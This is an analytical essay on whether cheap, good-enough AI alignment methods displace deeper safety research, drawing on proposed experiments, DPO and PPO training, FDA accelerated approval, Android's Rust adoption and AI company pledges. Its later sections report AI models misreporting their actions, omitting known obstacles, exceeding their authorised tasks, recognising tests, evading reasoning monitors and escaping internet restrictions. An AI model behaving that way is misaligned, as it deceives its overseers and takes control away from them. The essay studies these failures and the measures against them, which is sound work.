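The simplest experiment would be to ask AI researchers and managers to divide a company's safety budget. Everyone would read that the company is about to release an agent for handling customer records, and some would also read that it has a two-week method that removes every leak its tests can find. They would then divide 100 units of budget among a two-year project on a better training method, outside security testing and a faster launch. The outcome would be the share of people who give the two-year project at least 30 units.

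The company in the story should already have paid for the two-week method, so that everyone divides the same 100. Otherwise, support for the project could fall simply because there is less money left. People who don't read about the method should read something irrelevant of the same length, such as a description of a cheaper data centre.

A fall in support could still be sensible, because a method that removes most leaks leaves less for the project to do. Three groups would separate this from complacency:

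- **Group A** reads that the agent leaks 100 records a year.
- **Group B** reads that it leaked 100 records a year until the two-week method cut this to 10.
- **Group C** reads that it leaks 10 records a year and has never had a fix.

The difference between A and B is the total effect of the good-enough method. B and C face the same remaining problem, so if B supports the project less than C does, the likely reason is that a recent success has made people in B feel they have done enough.

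How many people would this take? Suppose 60% of one group supports the project and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ and p₂ as the two levels of support, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

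The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Before rounding, the first term is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Two groups need 770 people and three need 1,155. If only one in seven of those contacted responds, as with the policy graduates in the carbon tax study, researchers would have to contact about 8,100 people for the three-group survey, and there may not be that many who set safety budgets at AI companies.

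Running the same survey with 100 people per group would be a poor solution because it would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. The result would be statistically significant only if the measured fall was about 14 points or more, so any significant result would exaggerate a true fall of ten points.

Researchers have better ways to manage with fewer people. If they expect a fall of 15 points, the average in the climate experiments, they need about 171 people per group. They could also record how much each person gives the project, and ask each person about two similar companies, only one of which has the cheap method. If the amounts have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a fall of 5 would take about 393 people in each of two separate groups. If each person instead answers about both companies and the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, 118 people in total would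 be enough. But people who see both companies may guess what the survey is about, so the researchers can vary the order and check whether the first answers alone show an effect in the same direction.

If groups A and B supported the project equally, that would count against the concern. With 385 people per group, this result would rule out a fall in support of more than about seven percentage points, though not a smaller one. The main weaknesses are that the money is imaginary, volunteers may care more about safety than the typical manager does, and companies rarely let one person set a budget. Many AI researchers also already have firm opinions about RLHF, so the survey should describe an unfamiliar method.

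### A race with cheap and thorough safety

A laboratory game can use real money and competitors. The nearest existing example is Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They paired 338 people online as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so an average race lasted nine.

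The leader at the end won 100, or the players split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no such risk and kept the payments earned during the rounds.

Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The rules may help explain the first result, because a little recklessness was a good bet even at the highest risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other player does the same, they tie and earn 59 each. If the other player chooses Unsafe just once,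 that player wins with only a 10% chance of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99.

The more interesting findings come from analyses that Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect of race position was less certain. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice.

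This suggests that competitors copy each other's carelessness. It doesn't test substitution, because players had no good-enough safety method to choose and every version of the game had a rival.

A game about substitution could give each player three choices:

| Choice in each round | Steps forward | Chance of failure if the winner always chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 1.5 | 60% |
| Cheap method | 1.4 | 15% |
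| Thorough method | 1.0 | 2% |

The winner's chance of failure would be the average over its rounds. A failure would cost the winner all its earnings and every other player half of theirs, since real accidents also hurt people outside the company. The researchers would leave the cheap method out of a randomly chosen half of the races and compare how often players chose the thorough method with and without it.

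They would also have to compare how often the winner failed, because substitution can be worthwhile. Suppose that without the cheap method, players choose no safety work half the time and the thorough method half the time. With it, they choose the cheap method in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 20%. Use of the thorough method falls by more than half, but the average chance of failure also falls, from 31% to about 21%. More careful players might choose the thorough method in 90% of rounds and no safety work in the rest when the cheap method is unavailable. When it is available, they might choose the thorough method in only 20% of rounds and the cheap one in 80%. Their chance of failure would rise from about 8% to 12%.

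Players in a race react to each other, so each race counts as one observation, no matter how many decisions the players make. If use of the thorough method varies between races with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 15-point fall requires 44 races of each kind. With three players per race, that is 264 people.

If players chose the thorough method just as often when a good-enough one was available, that would weaken the concern that good-enough methods crowd out better ones. If they chose it less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because people often pick a middle option whatever it is. The races without a good-enough method should therefore include a different middle option unrelated to safety. Another version could make the thorough method faster for players who had used the good-enough one for several rounds. This would test whether people move on to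 a better method when using a good-enough one speeds it up, but not whether real alignment methods have that effect.

AI agents are a poor substitute for people in these races, although they could play thousands of them cheaply. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave Domingos and Han's game to seven AI models. Models that recalled the rules correctly could still lose track of the race or miscalculate payoffs. Their later choices could also change when the researchers changed only the labels for the two actions. Agents are useful for finding mistakes in a game before people play it, but Pham and colleagues don't treat them as substitutes for human participants.

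The version for up to five players could also mislead, because the total benefit stays the same however many people play. Let D be the number of players choosing Safe plus 1.5 times the number choosing Unsafe. Each Safe player earns 4 ÷ D − 1 in a round, and each Unsafe player earns 6 ÷ D. With two players, this gives the same payments as the original game. But if five players all choose Safe, each loses 0.2 a round. To test whether extra competitors make people less careful, an experiment would have to increase the benefit with the number of players.

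### Comparing topics before and after a cheap method

Surveys and games can't show what AI developers do with their own money. To find out, researchers could compare topics that a cheap method affected with similar topics that it didn't.

The Anthropic Fellows study is a good opportunity to test for substitution, because it gave developers automated fixes for ten faults at about the same time, in August 2026. Researchers could compare these with at least ten other faults that have public benchmarks but were not in the study. For each fault, they would count papers on deeper solutions, job advertisements and moves by established authors, from two years before the study to two years after it. They would also ask companies how much computing power they used to work on it. People who don't know the purpose of the comparison or the dates of the papers would decide which papers refine a good-enough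 fix and which pursue a deeper solution.

Suppose deeper work on the ten faults covered by good-enough fixes rises from 40 papers a year to 60, while deeper work on the other faults doubles from 20 to 40. If work on the covered faults had also doubled, it would have reached 80 papers a year. The estimate is therefore that the good-enough fixes displaced 20 papers a year, a quarter of the expected 80.

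This calculation assumes that the two sets of faults would have grown at the same rate, which the two years of earlier data help to check. The assumption could still be wrong if the study chose faults that were already well understood, since interest in them might have slowed anyway. Researchers who leave a covered fault may also move to one of the others, which exaggerates the effect. For example, if each set would have had 40 papers but ten papers' worth of work moves from the covered faults to the others, the covered faults have 30 papers and the others 50. The comparison then suggests a fall of 40%, when the true fall is 25%. Tracking individual authors would show whether they had moved in this way.

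Papers can also miss work inside companies. Job advertisements and computing power help with this, but only companies know how they used their computers.

If deeper work on faults with cheap fixes grew as fast as work on faults without them, the cheap fixes probably didn't displace much. If it grew faster, that would support the stepping-stone view, especially if the new papers built on the automated fixes.

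RLHF is much harder to study in this way because it became a commercial method shortly before ChatGPT brought a great deal of money into AI, and because it might have displaced mainly one topic, scalable oversight. If scalable oversight were compared with 19 other topics, it would come last by chance one time in 20, so a comparison with fewer topics couldn't reach the usual 5% significance threshold even if oversight came last.

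### Public deadlines for provisional methods

Companies could make substitution easier to detect by saying in advance when they expect to replace a method. A company that considers a method provisional would publish a short statement when it starts using it, covering:

- the faults that the method may leave
- the replacement it is working on, with the staff and computing power assigned to it
- the date by which it expects to switch
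- the evidence that would make it keep the old method instead

An outside auditor would check the statement on the date given and record whether the company had switched methods, shown that the old method is adequate, tried the replacement and found that it doesn't work, or moved the resources elsewhere. Only the last would be evidence of substitution, and the auditor would need budgets and experimental results to tell it from the others.

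Missed dates alone are weak evidence of substitution, because research often takes longer than people expect. Christiano's plans for RLHF and amplification were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5, even before RLHF had succeeded at anything. The auditor should therefore compare each delay with delays in the same company's product research. If oversight and product projects both take twice as long as planned, the company is bad at planning. If only the oversight projects do, and mostly after the good-enough method starts to work well, substitution is more likely, although oversight research may also be harder to predict.

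If companies usually switched on time, or usually had good evidence for not switching, that would count against the concern. The record would take years to become informative. If companies did one or the other in 14 of the first 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Companies that already intend to switch are also the most likely to publish a date for it, and the publicity may push them to keep to it. Voluntary statements would therefore understate substitution among companies that say nothing.

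### What happened when a cheaper algorithm arrived

Researchers can already examine one possible case of substitution. From 2023, many developers of open models, which anyone can download, trained them on human preferences with a new algorithm instead of an established reinforcement learning method, which needed more compute. Within two years, reinforcement learning was central to their training again.

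The established algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which does the last step of standard RLHF. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model slightly towards the answers that scored well. The cycle then repeats with new answers. PPO also requires a value model, which helps estimate how large each adjustment should be. Writing new answers is slow, and the system takes skill to tune.

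*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the cheaper algorithm, usually called DPO. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers, because it works directly on pairs of answers that people have already compared. The idea comes from rearranging the goal of RLHF. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. RLHF looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without drifting far from π₀, with a number β setting the penalty for drift. The solution is:

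π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β × log Z

The constant is almost impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. A model's probabilities therefore imply how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other, and DPO adjusts the probabilities to fit the choices people made. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio of the two probabilities is then four times as large as before, which implies that people would choose the preferred answer 80% of the time.

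The weakness is that only the ratio matters. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the ratio also rises fourfold. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, and these could be bad. PPO partly protects against this because the model keeps writing new answers during training, and the drift penalty applies to them.

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his online course that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models described as aligned had only learned from example answers. It took until the autumn to find settings that worked. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, the Allen Institute for AI then trained Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, with settings copied directly from an earlier model, Zephyr. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026)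 lists Meta's Llama 2 as using PPO in July 2023 and Llama 3 as using DPO a year later.

By then, researchers had evidence that PPO could do better. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers that people had labelled for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
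|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO, after training on safe examples | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO, after training on safe examples | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Four rounds of DPO, after training on safe examples | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Repeated DPO caught up on safety but not on helpfulness. It required generating new answers in each round and scoring them with a reward model, which gives up much of the saving that made DPO attractive. Removing confusing pairs from the data also raised the safety of ordinary DPO to 95.8%.

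PPO's advantage depended on expertise. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while a tuned version raised it from 38.6% to 44.4%. A developer that tried PPO briefly could reasonably have concluded that it made the model worse.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on the same five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average and 2.3 points higher on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO's whole safety advantage came from one dataset, on which both algorithms made the model less safe. Across the other four, DPO averaged slightly higher on safety. Better data improved some scores by up to eight points, so the choice of data could matter much more than the choice of algorithm.

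*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that the ranking of post-training methods can change with the size of the model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% of school mathematics problems when trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and 49.1% when trained with DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO, did worst at that size among the main methods that could be compared fairly, but best at seven billion parameters. Li didn't run reinforcement learning on the larger model or test safety.

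Reinforcement learning returned because it made models better at reasoning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, the catalyst. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) explains that GRPO saves money by omitting the value model. It has the model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average. Lambert and Timbers found that by 2026 several developers were using reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then training one general model to imitate them.

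The Allen Institute still used DPO for *Olmo 3* (2025), training the model first on examples, then with DPO and finally with reinforcement learning. The model improved at each stage. Lambert now considers DPO a path to a good model but "not to the best model", and thinks most large developers have the engineers to do something better.

In the meantime, DPO may have displaced PPO at Meta, which had used PPO and stopped. Without DPO, most open developers would probably have trained on examples alone, with no preference training. At the Allen Institute, DPO looks more like a stepping stone. The institute used it in 2023 and added reinforcement learning with checkable answers in November 2024, two months before R1. Researchers could test this more widely by recording when each developer adopted DPO and when it added reinforcement learning. If DPO users added reinforcement learning as early as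 other developers of similar size, DPO probably didn't hold them back. Size matters because small groups had more reason to choose DPO and would have found reinforcement learning harder anyway.

The episode shows that developers will return to an expensive method when it makes their models more capable, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so for safety. PPO and DPO train models toward the same goal using the same human judgements, so neither corrects a fault that the raters didn't notice. Replacing one with the other is very different from giving up on debate, which is meant to help people notice more faults.

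The return of reinforcement learning also doesn't mean that developers went back to a safer method. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several improvements to GRPO, but that too little is known about how well they work for safety training. One problem it identifies in the basic algorithm is that if all of a model's answers to a dangerous request are equally unsafe, the model learns nothing about safety from comparing them, because none scores above the average.

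## What has made developers finish the slower work

Developers of open models returned to reinforcement learning because it made their models more capable. Supporters of a method that mainly improves safety need another way to keep developers working on it once a cheaper method is in use. US drug regulators and Google's Android team have faced this problem, and their results are easier to measure than those of AI companies.

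### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before trials have shown that patients live longer or feel better. This is called accelerated approval, and it works in three steps:

1. The company shows that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.
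2. The FDA approves the drug, and the company starts selling it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial finds a benefit, the FDA grants regular approval. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

The surrogate measure is like the tests that a good-enough alignment method passes, and the confirmatory trial is like the slower work. A company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry the trial. Suppose the drug will earn 1,000 over its remaining years on the market, the trial costs 60, and the company thinks the drug has a 50% chance of passing. The company expects to end up with 440 if it runs the trial. If it doesn't, it keeps the full 1,000 unless the FDA withdraws the drug, so it runs the trial only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 56%. A company that is 90% sure of its drug expects 840 from running the trial, so it will run one if it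 thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 16%. Weak enforcement can therefore be enough to make a company finish its trial, but only if the company is confident in its drug.

Many trials run late. In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished trials. About a third of those had missed a planned completion date.

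*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at what the trials eventually showed for cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2023, each for one drug and one use. According to Oncology Nursing News, there were 129 approvals, of which 46 had more than five years of follow-up.

| After more than five years | Number out of 46 | Share |
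|---|---|---|
| **What happened to the approval** | | |
| The FDA granted regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| The drug left the market for that use | 10 | 22% |
| The trial was still running | 7 | 15% |
| **What the trial found** | | |
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Neither | 19 | 41% |
| No results yet | 7 | 15% |

If all seven unfinished trials succeeded, the share with a confirmed benefit would rise to 59%. OncLive notes that the researchers relied on published data, so they may have overestimated the benefit. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) found a similar share of withdrawals over a longer period, with 15 among 65 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval from 2009 to 2022.

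The FDA granted regular approval 29 times, but only 20 trials showed that patients lived longer or better. At least nine approvals must therefore have become permanent without that evidence. This can happen because conversions to regular approval can rely on surrogate measures again, as 29 of the 48 in Maestro Database (2024) did, so a company can formally finish the slower work without finding out whether its drug helps patients.

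AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this drop is due to short follow-up, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years when the study came out in 2024. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Short follow-up would tend to hide such a rise, so it is probably real.

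In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over unfinished trials. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and they break the law if they don't pursue a trial diligently. Congress also created a shorter procedure for withdrawing drugs, which an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press would let the agency act "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

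Early cases suggest that the powers matter. Under the old procedure, the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after first proposing it in October 2020. It first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months. In March 2024, it declined to approve a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, and the company said the only obstacle was how far patient enrollment in its confirmatory trials had progressed. Withholding approval is a stronger threat than a late withdrawal because it comes before the company has any sales to protect. But these are single cases. The 46 approvals with long follow-up all date from 2017 or earlier, so they can't show whether the new powers make more trials finish on time.

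Of the 46 accelerated approvals, 39 had reached a final decision, which is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that developers settle for good enough. But companies often finished late, and the FDA often accepted another indirect measure when they did, which supports a weaker form of the claim.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

Google's Android team changed its methods without a regulator forcing it to. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as past the end of the space it reserved for an image. Attackers can often use such an error to take control of a device. The programming languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid these errors. For decades, software makers kept using those languages and added protections, including tools that search code for mistakes, checks that run with the program, and sandboxes that limit the damage.

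Rust is a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error. Its first stable release did not come until 2015, and Google began supporting it in Android in 2021. Older memory-safe languages such as Java give programmers too little control for the lowest levels of an operating system, so the long delay was partly due to the lack of a suitable better method.

The following figures come from Google, by way of ThreatDown, The Hacker News (2025) and the company's own posts:

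| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Under 20% |

Rust cannot explain most of the early improvement. The number of flaws had already fallen by 62% in 2022, when Rust made up about 21% of new low-level code, according to Google (2022). Android developers were also writing much of their new code in Java and Kotlin, which prevent memory errors too, and Google was still improving its older protections.

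A comparison of the code itself gives better evidence for Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Google made the change manageable by focusing on new code. It said in 2022 that it aimed to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages, not to convert existing C and C++. This works because engineers and outside researchers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so most of the remaining flaws are in recent code. Suppose each year's new code adds 100 memory flaws, and people remove half of all existing flaws every year. The total settles at 200. If all new code is free of such flaws from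 then on, and none of the old code is converted, the total still falls to 100 after one year, 50 after two and 25 after three.

The change also let teams learn Rust gradually, and it saved them time. Vander Stoep compared code changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of Google engineers. Changes in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than changes in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He suspects review times improved between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience. Because the comparison was not an experiment, teams may have chosen Rust for the parts of the system that suited it best.

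Meanwhile, Vander Stoep says, the protections around C and C++ slowed both the software and its developers without giving enough assurance. As Google added more layers of protection, the old approach became harder to sustain, while switching became easier.

Google still uses the old memory protections as a backup to Rust. The one potential flaw in its Rust code was in a section where the programmer had to bypass some of the compiler's checks. Google caught it before release, and Android's existing memory protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

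Android is a good counterexample to the claim that developers settle for good-enough methods, but its approach would only partly work for alignment. An AI company could first use a more expensive oversight method only on new kinds of work, such as tasks that run for days, and keep its existing training for ordinary conversation. But engineers can't patch a fault that nobody can detect the way they patch old code, and the fault may pass from one model to the next if the company reuses a base model or its training data.

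### Promises that AI companies made

AI companies have mostly relied on promises. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of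 the total by 2026.

This episode supports the claim that developers leave slower work unfinished. It is weaker evidence that a good-enough method was the cause, because Leike blamed the priority given to products, not satisfaction with RLHF. Outsiders could not check the spending, and OpenAI faced no penalty for falling short except bad publicity and the loss of staff.

In 2023, the evaluation nonprofit METR proposed that companies write down which safeguards they need as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023 and committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026.

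The revision also supports the claim that developers settle for good-enough methods, though not because Anthropic had decided that its own were adequate. The pledge to stop applied only when safeguards were inadequate, which is when a company would lose most by stopping alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that the company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. But the company's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. AiNews quotes another clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

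OpenAI paused some model training in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said that many projects would stay paused until they met a higher security standard, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new systems first.

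The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, a large increase for a company to accept within weeks of an incident. But the extra computing power is used to watch and contain the models, not to develop a training method that would make them behave well when nobody is watching.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

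Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to choose between this persistence, which customers wanted, and a model that reliably stayed within its authority. It chose the safer option and paused the release.

The decision hurt OpenAI competitively. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than a month earlier. Because a new model would mostly have replaced one of its own products, OpenAI had less to lose by being cautious. The same replacement effect usually discourages investment in a better method.

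Customers would also have noticed these faults. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision to hold back the model as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. A company can have reason to hold back a product that misleads paying customers even if it cares little about hidden dangers.

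OpenAI did not turn to a slower method either. It hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use the results in later GPT-6 models. Seven weeks later, it announced GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". In a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline.

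Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI released it even though it was less candid about obstacles than the model already on sale. The episode is evidence against the claim that companies will release anything that sells. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will finish a better method, because seven weeks is enough for another round of training but not for long-term research like the work on debate.

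### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases.

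With a safety case, a good-enough method that passes every test might no longer be sufficient by itself. Under ordinary testing, a company can go ahead if its tests find nothing wrong. A safety case requires the company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from faults that its tests might miss.

OpenAI's guidelines cover reviews of the training data and of the graders that score a model's work, stress tests, and checks on whether the model can tell when it is being tested. Staff would write down in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve the run, and the company would have to be able to pause it and undo its effects.

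All three work for OpenAI, so the rule's force depends on how willing they are to say no to their own company. thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by specialists in safety assurance, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have developed so far. One difficulty is the shared mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues described.

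By 18 November, OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. It trains frontier models without access to the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI says it takes these precautions because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. This is evidence against the idea that the success of current training has persuaded OpenAI that the problem is solved. The company seems to know that its methods are inadequate, and for now it is compensating with containment and monitoring.

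### Proposals to bind every company

OpenAI has also asked for rules that would apply to its competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

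On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before building a model beyond the current limit. For the first limit, this would mean showing that it could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI cited its pause in September, after another agent escaped its internet restrictions, as an example of caution that put it at a disadvantage.

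To decide when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that always gives the right next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

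The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It resembles the FDA's new power to refuse approval until a trial is under way, since the developer would have to produce evidence before proceeding. Without an enforcer, however, it is another voluntary promise. Perplexity could help decide when a company needs better safeguards, but it does not measure whether the safeguards work.

InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the delay is evidence that developers sometimes slow down without a binding commitment. It doesn't show that they will use the time to finish a better method.

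### What the successes have in common

| Case | Penalty for not finishing | Low cost of switching | Measure of the remaining fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | Loss of sales, but slow before 2022 | No | Confirmatory trial, often with another surrogate | Final decision on 39 of 46 approvals |
| Android | None | Yes, for new code | Reported flaws | Memory flaws fell by more than three-quarters in five years |
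| Superalignment pledge | None | No | None | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | No | The company's own tests | Anthropic dropped the pledge |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None from outside | Yes, with GPT-6 Astra still on sale | Tests of deception and scope | OpenAI released another model after seven weeks |

Android and accelerated drug approval both had a way to measure what the faster method had missed. Google's engineers couldn't conclude that their protections were good enough, because researchers kept reporting memory flaws. A drug company must pay for its own measurement and may lose its product because of the result, so the FDA also needs deadlines and a believable threat. Google didn't need a threat because the better method soon saved it work.

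A deadline seems to achieve much less when the measure is poor. If a regulator told AI companies to replace a provisional alignment method by a certain date, they could do what many drug companies did and show that the replacement improved the same indirect scores. Penalties for failures, such as the liability thresholds in the earlier invented example, are similarly weak if nobody can trace the failure to the method.

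These are only five cases, and they differ in many ways, so they can't show how much each feature contributed. Google also had a strong commercial reason to fix its flaws, and drug companies could not legally sell anything without FDA approval. AI companies face no comparable gatekeeper in the United States.

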